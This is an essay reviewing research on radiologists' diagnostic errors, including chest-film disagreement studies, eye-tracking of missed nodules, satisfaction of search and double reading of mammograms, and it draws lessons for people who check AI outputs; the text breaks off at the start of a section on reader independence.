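# What Radiologist Error Research Implies for Human Review of AI Outputs

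## How radiologists read, and the discovery that experts miss findings (1947 to 1967)

Radiologist error research studies how often trained people miss or misjudge what a medical image shows, why they do so, and what helps. It began in the United States in 1947, after five specialists read the same chest X-rays for tuberculosis and disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier readings, far more than anyone had expected. Radiologists, psychologists and statisticians have been measuring the problem ever since. From the late 1990s radiologists also had to check suggestions from software, and they now check those from AI. The research is therefore relevant to the many other occupations that have only recently had to ask how well an expert can catch occasional mistakes in a long run of mostly sound material when a machine produced some of it.

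### From image to report

A reader is a trained person, usually a radiologist, who interprets medical images. Each image comes with a request from another doctor, who may ask a specific question or write only "chest pain". The reader searches the image for departures from normal anatomy, decides which ones matter, considers their possible causes, and writes an opinion for the doctor who asked. Clinical context matters a good deal. *Discrepancy and Error in Radiology* (Brady, Ó Laoide and colleagues, 2012) describes a radiologist who received a chest film with the clinical details left blank and dictated "No evidence of leprosy". When an angry chest physician demanded an explanation, the radiologist replied that he had no idea what the physician was worried about.

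The raw material is shades of grey, typically 256 of them in a digital image. Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, describes the job as finding the few variations in grey that mean something and ignoring the rest. This is hard because healthy people differ so much that the range of normal overlaps the range of abnormal. Training helps: by Bruno's estimate a radiologist has seen well over 60,000 studies before qualifying. (A "study" here is one examination of one patient, whether a single film or a scan with hundreds of slices.)

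Radiologists make two kinds of error. In a perceptual error, the reader does not see an abnormality that others can see afterwards. In one chest film that Bruno reproduces, a skilled and experienced specialist twice missed a swallowed coin lodged in the oesophagus. In an interpretive error, which radiologists usually call "cognitive", the reader sees the finding but misjudges it. For example, a thickened stretch of bowel on a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays) may mean infection, a failing blood supply or inflammatory bowel disease, which can look alike. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016), perceptual errors make up 60 to 80% of the total and interpretive errors 20 to 40%.

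Those shares deserve some caution because errors are normally classified from the written report, which omits a spot whether the reader dismissed it or never noticed it. Researchers later used eye-tracking to tell the two cases apart.

### The basic measures

A miss, or false negative, is an abnormality that is present but the reader does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a normal case that the reader reports as abnormal. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy was already using both terms this way in 1947. Judging a reader requires both measures, because a reader who calls every film abnormal has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Prevalence is the share of cases in a batch that have the abnormality the reader is looking for.

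All of this also applies to a person who checks AI outputs. The abnormal cases are the wrong outputs, and prevalence is the share of outputs that are wrong. Sensitivity becomes the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects.

Screening is routine testing of people without symptoms. To recall someone is to call them back for further tests. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 women whose breast X-rays each had two readers. The programme recalled 1,366 of the women (4.8%) and detected 148 cancers, about 5 per 1,000 women. Another 16 were interval cancers, or 0.56 per 1,000. An interval cancer was not necessarily missed at the screen, because the tumour may have been invisible or not yet present.

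### The chest-film studies

During the Second World War, the American authorities X-rayed huge numbers of soldiers and civilians, mostly to find tuberculosis. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) recounts that the administrators of veterans' affairs wanted to know which kind of X-ray picture worked best. Small films were cheaper than the large celluloid film that hospitals used. Carl Birkelo and five colleagues, including Yerushalmy, ran a study to compare the kinds of picture, not to test radiologists, and published it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1947.

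*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes how the team X-rayed everyone in a Veterans' Administration institution, about 1,200 people, four times, once each on 35-millimetre film, a small stereoscopic film, a large paper negative and a large celluloid film. Five radiologists and chest specialists read all four sets independently. They had met several times beforehand to agree on terms, so differences in vocabulary alone don't explain their later disagreements. Two to three months after finishing, they read the celluloid set again.

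On the 1,256 celluloid films alone, one reader found 56 people with signs suggestive of tuberculosis, another found 100, and the other three readers' counts fell in between.

The team could easily have mistaken the inconsistency of one man, "reader N", for a weakness in the three cheaper formats. N picked out 59 positive cases on celluloid and missed between 24 and 30% of them on the other formats. But when Yerushalmy compared N's two readings of the celluloid films, he found that N had missed 22% of the cases on the first reading that he called positive on the second. N's inconsistency therefore accounted for most of the cheaper formats' apparent weakness. Once Yerushalmy had pooled the five readers' opinions, none of the four formats came out ahead.

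In 1949 the San Francisco radiologist Henry Garland followed with a report on the same phenomenon, and he added to it over the next ten years. In his summary figures, which later writers repeat, experienced readers missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease, called about 2% of the clear films abnormal, and contradicted themselves about 20% of the time on a second reading.

Writers on this subject are careless about what such percentages are shares of. Lysen writes that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. In the veterans' study, figures that large only make sense as shares of the films that somebody thought abnormal. Two readers who call 56 and 100 of the 1,256 films positive can disagree on at most 156 of them, or 12%. Brady's table of past studies lists different observers in 1949 as reading 10 to 20% of chest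 films differently.

### How the profession took it

Doctors at first reacted badly to the reports that experts missed findings. The editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called the reports "astonishing". Garland recalled that a friend, a well-known professor of radiology, hoped he would drop the subject because it was so bad for morale. Others accepted the numbers but assumed they applied to other people.

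Codes heard of the Birkelo study as a student in 1948 and attributed its results to poor film or tired readers. In his Brazilian doctoral thesis, *Êrro de Observação nos Cadastros Torácicos e Sua Correção* (1956), he called this scepticism unjustifiable. He also quotes a Danish account of how doctors there assumed that any chief physician of a clinic would find practically all the cases. The organisers of a national tuberculosis survey in Denmark ran a trial before relying on that assumption, and the results persuaded them to have every film read twice.

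In 1949, British researchers found that readers of south Wales coal miners' films could not agree on which lungs were normal and which showed enough dust disease to qualify for compensation. When British readers then appeared to disagree slightly less than American ones, some suspected that the British films were easier to read. To test this, Garland and the British physician A. L. Cochrane had six British and three American radiologists read the same set of films under supervision.

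Francis Weber, who headed tuberculosis control at the US Public Health Service, made a fair defence of the profession in the editorial that accompanied Yerushalmy's paper. The lesions in these surveys were small and faint, and readers saw almost all gross disease. Other branches of medicine were probably no better, but their errors were harder to find because a physical examination, unlike a film, can't be kept and read again. Garland collected studies showing that doctors also disagreed about emphysema, malnutrition in children and heart tracings. Weber also relayed the first proposed remedy, that two people should read every survey film independently. By 1967 there was enough material for a book, M. J. Smith's *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*.

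### Thirty per cent and three per cent

Almost every later account cites two error rates, about 30% in retrospective studies and 3 to 5% in day-to-day work. Brady takes both from Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist who wrote about error and malpractice for decades. Much of the gap between the two rates arises because they use different denominators.

Suppose a department reads 1,000 studies, 100 of them abnormal. Its readers miss 30 of the abnormal studies and, at Garland's rate of 2%, wrongly flag 18 of the 900 normal ones.

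| | Abnormal studies | Normal studies | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as abnormal | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Reported as normal | 30 | 882 | 912 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 30 misses amount to 30% of the 100 abnormal studies, but only 3% of all 1,000 reports contain a miss. Adding the false alarms brings the number of wrong reports to 48, or 4.8%. Both of the famous figures can therefore come from the same readers on the same day. Garland himself had made this point in 1959, with an example of 100 films.

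A 30% miss rate produces errors in only 3% of all reports because the example assumes that 10% of studies are abnormal. If 10 of the 1,000 studies were abnormal, the same miss rate would put a miss in 0.3% of reports; if 500 were, it would put one in 15%. So if half of a hospital's studies are abnormal and its audits still find errors in 3 to 5% of reports, the difference in denominators can't fully explain the gap between that figure and the 30% miss rate. Either the hospital's radiologists catch far more than 70% of ordinary abnormalities, which is plausible if most of those are obvious, or the audits overlook many of the misses.

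Bruno concludes from a rough calculation that the great majority of radiologists' errors either go undetected or do no harm. He takes 4% as the lowest error rate anyone has measured (Brady's range starts at 3%), applies it to nearly 500 million American imaging examinations a year, and divides by 30,000 radiologists to get roughly 700 errors each per year. He then makes a second estimate from Pennsylvania harm reports, in which slightly under 5% of cases involved radiology, and a national estimate of 12 million diagnostic errors a year. This gives about 19 per radiologist. The inputs are crude, but the two results differ more than thirtyfold, so the conclusion could hold even if the inputs are well off.

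Anyone who measures human review of AI needs to distinguish the share of all outputs that a reviewer judges correctly from the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. If 3% of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 97% of the time and catch none of the errors.

### Who decides what was missed

Counting missed cases requires knowing who is actually sick, but in 1947 the only way to find out was to use the tests being evaluated. Yerushalmy called this a vicious circle. He got around it by pooling 20 readings for each person, from five readers on each of four kinds of film, and counting a person as positive if at least 11 readings were positive. That gave 62 people. In 21 of them, the disease was so plain that all 20 readings were positive. For the other 41, he estimated that any single reading had a 27.6% chance of missing the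 disease.

Yerushalmy acknowledged that the dividing line "must, of necessity, be arbitrary", and his printed counts show that the miss rate depends heavily on where it is drawn. For the 62 people above the line, 17% of the individual readings were misses. Another 29 people had between 6 and 10 positive readings, and he thought some of them probably had signs of tuberculosis too. Lowering the line to include them raises the miss rate to 32%, even though the films and the readers are the same.

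A panel also cannot correct for what all its members overlook. Yerushalmy argued that several independent readers were unlikely to miss the same case. That is true of random slips but less true of faint lesions, which are hard for every reader to see. If all five readers missed such a lesion on every film, the chest counted as healthy.

Surgery or an autopsy can sometimes show whether a radiologist's reading was correct, but Bruno points out that such confirmation is seldom available and that pathologists who re-examine the same specimens also vary considerably in their diagnoses. In practice, radiologists mostly define an error as a substantial departure from what a group of peers would say, so the choice of peers matters. When specialist neuroradiologists reread brain and spine scans that general radiologists had reported, they found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in another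 21%. Brady and colleagues count a discrepancy as an error only where the correct interpretation is not in dispute. Many of the other discrepancies are reasonable disagreements between competent people.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe that they would have predicted it. Brady lists a 1993 study that comes close to measuring its size. Researchers went back to earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had been revealed by a later one. Reviewers who did not know the outcome found signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier films. When they knew what had turned up later, they found signs in 75%. This suggests that a good part of what looks like negligence in court, or in a post-mortem on any failed review, comes from knowing where to look.

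Even in a careful audit, the miss rate can depend heavily on who judges the films. AuntMinnie's *UK group finds high miss rate for lung cancers on chest x-rays* describes a British group that examined 44 earlier chest films from patients with lung cancer. The supervising radiologist thought that 17 showed a possible cancer which nobody had reported. Two readers then judged those 17 and agreed that 8 were abnormal, split on 5, and both considered the other 4 normal or practically undetectable. The miss rate is 39% by the supervisor's count and 18% if both readers have to agree that a film was abnormal.

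### Whether experts have got any better

Radiologists often say that their error rates have not changed. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015), a review in *RadioGraphics*, states that the overall prevalence of error in practice does not appear to have changed since the first estimates, which it dates to the 1960s. Shore (2007), in *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, discusses an article in which Berlin argued that the medical community had known about its high error rates for some fifty years.

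The most striking support comes from a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital. Three experienced abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written themselves. According to Brady, they had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Bruno gives roughly the same two figures but reverses them, with the higher rate for colleagues' reports. Both rates are close to the 30% found sixty years earlier, despite major changes in equipment.

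Garland's 30% is only loosely comparable to the 2010 figures. It was the share of abnormal films that readers missed, whereas the 2010 figures are the share of all reread scans that produced a disagreement, whichever reading was right. Readers could have improved a great deal or got worse between the two studies and still produced both results.

Miss rates still vary between tasks today. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, includes one study in which single readers had a sensitivity of 33% for lung cancer on chest films, and another in which they reached 76% on barium enemas, which are X-ray examinations of the large bowel. Readers also differ within one task. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* tested four experienced radiologists on CT scans from a British lung cancer screening trial. Working alone, they had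 sensitivities of 62, 79, 80 and 89%, which means the best missed about one finding in nine and the worst more than one in three.

The choice of cases probably explains much of why the miss rate seems to have stayed near 30%. A test made up of Yerushalmy's 21 plain cases would have shown no misses, and one made up of his other 41 would have shown a miss rate of about 28%. Researchers have little reason to build a test that everyone passes. Better equipment also changes what readers look for, since a CT scan can reveal nodules too small to show on a 1940s chest film. A proper test of progress would give the same images to successive generations of readers, but the usual comparison is between tuberculosis on wartime film and abdominal CT. The evidence suggests that experts still miss a substantial share of subtle findings on modern images, but it doesn't justify treating 30% as a constant of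 human vision or as a default miss rate for people who check AI.

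## Where in the act of reading a miss arises (1962 to 2017)

In the 1970s researchers began recording where readers' eyes went, to distinguish abnormalities the reader never looked at from those the reader saw and dismissed. Directing the reader to the right spot can address the first kind of miss, but a reader who has already dismissed an abnormality needs a reason to reconsider it.

### Three kinds of miss

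When people look at a picture, their eyes jump from point to point and pause at each for roughly a quarter of a second. Researchers call these pauses fixations. Sharp vision comes only from the centre of the retina, which takes in about 2 to 4 degrees of the scene, so an eye tracker shows fairly well which parts of a film a reader has examined in detail.

The radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine, working with Dennis Carmody, published the best-known use of this method in 1978. Their readers searched chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. The researchers knew where each nodule was. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, for each nodule that a reader failed to report, they measured how long the reader's gaze had stayed within 2.8 degrees of it, about 3 centimetres on a film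 60 centimetres away.

A miss counted as a search error if the reader's gaze never landed on the nodule. It counted as a recognition error if the gaze landed there for less than 600 milliseconds, meaning that the reader had looked at the nodule without picking it out from the background. If the gaze stayed longer, the miss counted as a decision error, on the assumption that the reader had noticed something and judged it harmless. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

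A British replication found even fewer failures of search. In *Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004), seven experienced radiologists read 120 chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of the nodules. The study tracked the eyes of four of the radiologists on a subset of images containing 33 nodules. These four fixated at least once on every nodule they missed, and their gaze on a missed nodule lasted 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as on a detected one.

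| Kind of miss | Gaze on the missed nodule | Kundel's group, 1978 | Manning and colleagues, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Never landed near it | 30% | 0% |
| Recognition | Landed, but for less than the cut-off | 25% | 35% |
| Decision | Stayed longer than the cut-off | 45% | 65% |

The first column uses a cut-off of 0.6 seconds and the second uses 1 second. Manning's decision share would have been the same or higher with the shorter cut-off. But four readers and 33 nodules probably produced only a few dozen misses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

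The line between recognition errors and decision errors is the weakest part of the scheme. Accounts differ even on the original cut-off, which *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) gives as 0.48 seconds. A subtle lesion may also take longer to recognise than an obvious one, and a long gaze does not show what the reader was thinking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which radiologists talked aloud as they read, so that the researchers could hear whether they had considered a spot and rejected it. Fewer misses counted as decision errors by that test than by gaze time alone. There is stronger evidence that readers' eyes land on most of the nodules they miss on chest films.

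Manning and colleagues also measured the size, contrast and edge sharpness of each nodule and combined them into an index of how much it should stand out. The missed nodules scored no lower than the detected ones. The researchers concluded that a sharper picture would not necessarily help, because readers had trouble telling nodules from normal anatomy that looks similar.

Readers can't reliably report which kind of error they are prone to, or even where they have looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people searched ordinary scenes for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer's sincere claim to have checked everything is therefore poor evidence that they did.

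### The mix changes with the task

Radiologists read a chest CT scan by scrolling through its slices. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues watched 24 radiologists do this and found two habits. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through its depth, whereas "scanners" looked widely across each slice before moving to the next. Search errors made up about 60% of the scanners' misses and 30% of the drillers', according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*.

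Diagnostic Imaging reported another CT study in which radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds on a scan and looked at or near only 26.7% of the lung tissue. That tissue contained far more than its share of the nodules, between 86 and 143 of the 157 depending on the reader, because experts know where nodules tend to be and use their peripheral vision to choose where to look next. Readers also differed in how often they reported a nodule after looking at or near it. One reported 47 of 100 such nodules, and another 103 of 124.

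The mix of search, recognition and decision errors differs in other types of scan. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of a simulated flight through the large bowel in which readers made almost no search errors, and most misses were failures to recognise what they had looked at. In three-dimensional breast imaging, missed tiny calcium deposits were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mainly recognition errors. Decision errors were relatively rare in lung CT, probably because a slice shows a nodule without the ribs and vessels that overlap it on a plain film.

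The percentages from 1978 therefore describe nodules on chest films, and there is no reason to expect the same split among people checking an AI's contract summaries. It is just as worth asking, though, whether they missed an error because they never reached the faulty sentence or because they read it and accepted it.

### Satisfaction of search

In 1962 the radiologist W. J. Tuddenham suggested that readers who find one abnormality may feel they have explained the film and so stop looking. This became known as satisfaction of search, a term that now covers any case in which finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another, whatever the reason. Tuddenham proposed teaching radiologists to scan films in a fixed order, and suggested an automatic scanning device for training them. Nobody properly tested the idea behind these proposals for almost thirty years.

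It is hard to test whether finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss the next. Taylor cites a study of bone X-rays with several findings, in which readers detected the first about 78% of the time and the second and third about 40%. Part of that drop would occur even without such an effect, because readers tend to find the easiest abnormality first.

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, University of Iowa, 1990) avoided this problem by testing the same lesion under two conditions. The group took images with real abnormalities and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule elsewhere. They scored only readers' reports of the original abnormality, which was identical in both versions. Readers detected it less accurately when the nodule was present.

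Over the next decade the group's results counted against Tuddenham's explanation. In 1991 they found that radiologists spent as long on films with the extra nodule as on films without it. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists and reported, in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), that gaze on missed abnormalities averaged 7.8 seconds with the nodule present and 7.45 seconds without it. The readers had looked at the second abnormality for several seconds and not reported it, rather than ending their search before they reached it.

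Two rival explanations gained acceptance. One is that finding an abnormality primes the reader to look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second items when the two were identical, though they still missed some. The other is that the first finding continues to occupy attention and memory. Adamo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with scattered letters in which people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared as soon as they found it.

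Another possibility is that the reader sees the second abnormality just as clearly but requires more evidence before reporting it. By counting false alarms, researchers can distinguish this stricter threshold from a loss of accuracy, meaning a reduced ability to tell abnormal from normal. A reader with a stricter threshold misses more abnormalities but also raises fewer false alarms.

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) found the second pattern. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, with and without an added nodule. The nodule did not change their accuracy on other abnormalities or the time they spent, but it made them markedly more reluctant to report those abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed their early film studies, they found the same reluctance and also a loss of accuracy. They could not explain why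 the loss had since disappeared, but suggested that changes in training and practice might be responsible. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, then tested 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day, and the added nodule again reduced both correct reports and false alarms.

Bruno takes the 2015 result as a sign that earlier writers may have overestimated the problem. That seems too generous, because a patient whose second abnormality goes unreported is no better off if the reader's underlying accuracy was intact.

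The idea of early stopping has since regained some support. In a 2013 CT study, radiologists (mostly trainees) spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, so total time barely changed. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Satisfaction of search* that many earlier studies missed the shorter search elsewhere because total time includes time spent examining and reporting the first finding.

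One study asked people to look for faint faces in pictures of forests, where some faces were easy to see and others hard. Sixty members of the public found 58% of the hard faces when the picture held no other face, but 48% when it also held an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they searched for 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. People who stopped sooner after finding one face also tended to show a larger drop in detection. Eighteen radiologists did the same task at a congress in Vienna, and their detection of hard faces fell from 69% to 50% when an easy one was present.

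The participants searched pictures of forests rather than chest images, and had an average of only 30 seconds per picture. The results also don't account for the 1998 recordings, in which readers looked at the missed abnormality for more than seven seconds. The two sets of findings are compatible if people stop early when they have a lot to search and little time, and become reluctant to report more when the whole image is in front of them. These problems need different remedies, because making reviewers continue to the end addresses early stopping but not a shift in their threshold for reporting.

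### The first glance and the gorilla

Experts take in much of an image's information before they start searching it. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest films for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists still classified about 70% of the films correctly, compared with nearly all with unlimited time.

In later experiments, radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but they did no better than guessing when asked to mark the suspicious place on an outline of the breast. They could even tell the cases apart from an image of the patient's other, healthy breast, or from a mammogram taken three years before the cancer became visible. They had apparently learned to sense something in the overall texture of the tissue.

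This ability probably helps explain why experts find abnormalities faster and with fewer eye movements than beginners. But *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) points out that the supporting evidence comes from single flat images. A CT scan has no one image that shows the whole case. The review also cites experiments in which a brief preview of a scene gave no benefit to the search that followed.

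The efficiency has a drawback, as Drew, Võ and Wolfe showed in 2013 by inserting a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan. They asked 24 radiologists to search a series of cases for nodules. The gorilla appeared in five slices of the last case and was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while concentrating on something else.

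The radiologists who missed the gorilla still spent nearly 6 seconds on the five slices where it appeared, and their gaze rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. By the 1978 scheme, most of these misses were recognition errors. The readers were looking for small, round, white spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

Several radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that the patient might have a tumour. That objection is fair, and 20 misses of a single picture are not enough to estimate how often doctors overlook real incidental findings. Taylor describes a more realistic test, in which researchers showed radiologists chest films from which they had removed a collarbone. About 40% of the radiologists noticed, compared with 83% when the request mentioned a search for spreading cancer, which gave them a reason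 to examine the bones.

The experiment also doesn't show that experts are unusually prone to missing unexpected objects. In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did during a matching task. They interpreted this as a sign of skill, since the analysts were filtering out what was irrelevant to the match. The practical lesson is only that expertise gives little protection against kinds of error the expert isn't looking for.

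### Causes in hospital records

Hospital audits cover far more cases than the laboratory studies, but auditors have to infer the cause of an error afterward. The most widely used classification dates from 1992, according to Radiopaedia's *Errors in diagnostic radiology*. In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) applied a revised version with 12 categories to 656 delayed diagnoses. These contained 1,279 errors, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*.

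Simple failures to see a finding were the largest group, and satisfaction of search accounted for about half as many errors. The other ten categories, including faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge, each made up a small share. Of the initial misses, 54% occurred on plain X-rays and 31% on CT scans. In 30% of the cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination.

The figure for satisfaction of search may be too high. An auditor can see that a radiologist reported one abnormality and omitted another, but not whether the first caused the omission. Some readers would have missed the second abnormality anyway. Berbaum could distinguish these cases in his experiments because they included a version of the same image without the first finding.

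Taylor draws on a larger series from Boston Children's Hospital, where reviewers had checked more than 477,000 cases since 2003. They found 11,346 discrepancies between the original report and what later review and the patient's outcome showed. This rate of 2.4% is a little below the usual 3 to 5% for everyday practice. Taylor does not break these discrepancies down by cause, but quotes a range of 48 to 80% for the share of radiological errors that are perceptual. Waite and colleagues give 42 to 80%.

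These ranges are easy to misread because "perceptual" has two meanings. Waite and colleagues note that in practice radiologists apply the word to every omission. By that usage, all the misses in the 1978 experiment were perceptual, including the 45% in which the reader had apparently studied the nodule and dismissed it. So an audit that labels 70% of errors "perceptual" does not show that 70% of the errors happened because radiologists failed to look. A hospital that buys software to direct their gaze because of that figure may be addressing the wrong problem.

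### What each kind of miss demands of a remedy

Pointing to a place on the image can correct a search error, because the reader had not looked there. It may also correct a recognition error by making the reader look for longer. It helps much less when the reader has already studied the spot for three seconds and judged it to be a vessel. That reader needs new evidence, such as an earlier film, a different type of scan or a colleague's reasoned opinion.

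A long look that ends in dismissal is a warning sign of a possible miss, because radiologists in Manning's recordings made 80% of their correct decisions that an area was clear within a second. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski tried to use this by showing readers the film again with circles around the places where their gaze had stayed longest. Readers' performance improved by 16% with the circles and did not improve on a second look without them. Wu and Wolfe caution that in other tasks, showing people where they had looked did not help.

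Satisfaction of search has been hard to reduce. A written checklist did not help in one experiment, although *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) notes that users had to look away from the image to read it. Asking radiologists to describe aloud what they were examining reduced these misses.

By inference, a person reviewing an AI's list of findings is in much the same position as Berbaum's readers with the added nodule, though these experiments did not establish this. The list supplies a first finding, often an obvious one, before the reviewer starts searching. The reviewer may then stop searching early, focus mostly on confirming the listed findings, or become reluctant to add others.

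The closest test is *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007). Sixteen observers read 57 chest films with and without an added nodule. Simulated computer prompts marked every added nodule and gave no false alarms. The observers reported more of the nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without prompts, but they still did worse on the other abnormalities when a nodule was present, by about as much as the earlier readers. They also seemed to apply a stricter threshold for reporting, though that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

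The prompts therefore neither eliminated satisfaction of search nor clearly made it worse. They marked one kind of lesion on a still image, while a current AI system may list all its findings and draft the report. This could free the reviewer to look elsewhere or give the impression that there is nothing more to find. If the inference holds, a reviewer should search for findings the AI may have missed before seeing the ones it reported, since the letter experiments suggest that a finding interferes most with the search for others while it remains in view.

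## Two readers instead of one (1990s to 2022)

In double reading, two readers interpret the same case. The editorial that accompanied Yerushalmy's 1947 paper proposed it for tuberculosis surveys, and European breast screening programmes later made it routine. A second reader can correct errors of search, recognition and decision. How much double reading helps depends on whether the two readers make different mistakes and on what happens when they disagree.

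### Ways of combining two opinions

Readers agree about most screening cases. In Norway, two readers each score a mammogram from 1 to 5 for the probability of cancer. *Screening-detected breast cancers* reports that in 5.3% of 1,033,870 screenings, one reader gave the lowest score and the other gave a higher one. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that readers at a Dublin centre disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings. A programme needs a rule for deciding cases on which the readers disagree.

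The simplest rule is to recall every woman whom either reader wants to recall. This catches every cancer that either reader spots, but it also keeps every false alarm that either one raises. The opposite rule is to recall a woman only if both readers want to. If each reader catches 75% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, this second rule catches only 56%, fewer than either reader would catch alone. A company that blocks an AI output only when two reviewers both object is using this second rule.

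Most programmes choose something in between. The two readers may discuss the case until they agree, or the programme may use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides. In Dublin, panels of three to five radiologists regularly reviewed the disagreements and sent 40% of the women for further tests. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) also describes "pseudo-arbitration", in which a third reader interprets the case without knowing what the other two disagreed about, and that reading is final. In a 1978 test with eight radiologists and 100 chest films, pseudo-arbitration worked best of the methods tried and reduced errors by 37%.

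Programmes also have to decide whether to use blinded reading, in which the second reader can't see the first reader's decision. The software in English breast screening has a setting for blinded reading, which shows "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

### Why Europe adopted it and the United States mostly did not

Many European countries run breast screening as an organised public programme, with central records and readers who interpret mammograms for hours at a time. Readers in England must interpret at least 5,000 a year. In such programmes, a second reading adds little time or cost. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put the average reading time for a digital mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds, and in the Dutch programme radiologists account for less than a tenth of the cost of a screen. Britain has also trained radiographers,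 who take the images, to read them. RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* cites a study in which radiographers did as well as radiologists in key respects.

The European recommendation rests on less evidence than the wide use of double reading would suggest. The Commission's panel pooled three studies covering 252,240 women and estimated that double reading with discussion or arbitration raises sensitivity from 75% to 83% and specificity from 95% to 96%. A partly different set of studies suggested 37 more cancers detected per 100,000 screens, 48 fewer interval cancers and 482 more recalls, though the recall estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. All three accuracy studies used film, which digital mammography has replaced, and the panel found no estimate of the effect on deaths. Its members split ten to nine, with one abstention, on whether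 the benefits were small or moderate. They recommended double reading conditionally and noted that less experienced readers gained more from a partner.

American authorities looked at much the same evidence but did not require double reading. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Saving Women's Lives* (2005) noted that the United States also used it less than other countries did. In *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), the same two bodies declined to recommend adding it to federal mammography rules. Successful foreign programmes combined double reading with high reading volumes and systematic feedback, and nobody could say how much each part contributed.

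Money and professional boundaries were also obstacles to double reading in the United States. Susan Harvey, a Vermont radiologist, told CancerNetwork that most American radiologists could not bill for a second reading. At her hospital, second readings of 25,368 mammograms took 375 hours a year, a little under a fifth of one full-time post. When the Institute of Medicine suggested training technologists as readers, as Britain had done, the American College of Radiology immediately condemned the idea, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

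American radiologists also recalled far more women than Dutch radiologists did. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) cite an American study in which individual radiologists recalled between 7.7% and 17.2% of women. Their own Dutch readers recalled 0.9% to 1.5%. A second reader who can only add recalls is probably less welcome where the first reader already recalls one woman in ten.

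American trials of double reading gave mixed results. In *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996) formed 131 pairs from a national random sample of radiologists who had read a set of 79 mammograms, and calculated what each would gain from a partner. According to a summary, *Double-reading mammograms may not be better* (1997), pairing raised the rate of correctly detected cancers by 8 to 14% on average and the false alarm rate by 4 to 10%, but in some pairs false alarms rose much more than detections. At one American hospital, described in Diagnostic Imaging, the second radiologist read about 60 cases in five minutes, while the first had taken 90 minutes. The second reading found 18 more cancers, an increase of 2.5%.

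### What independence is worth

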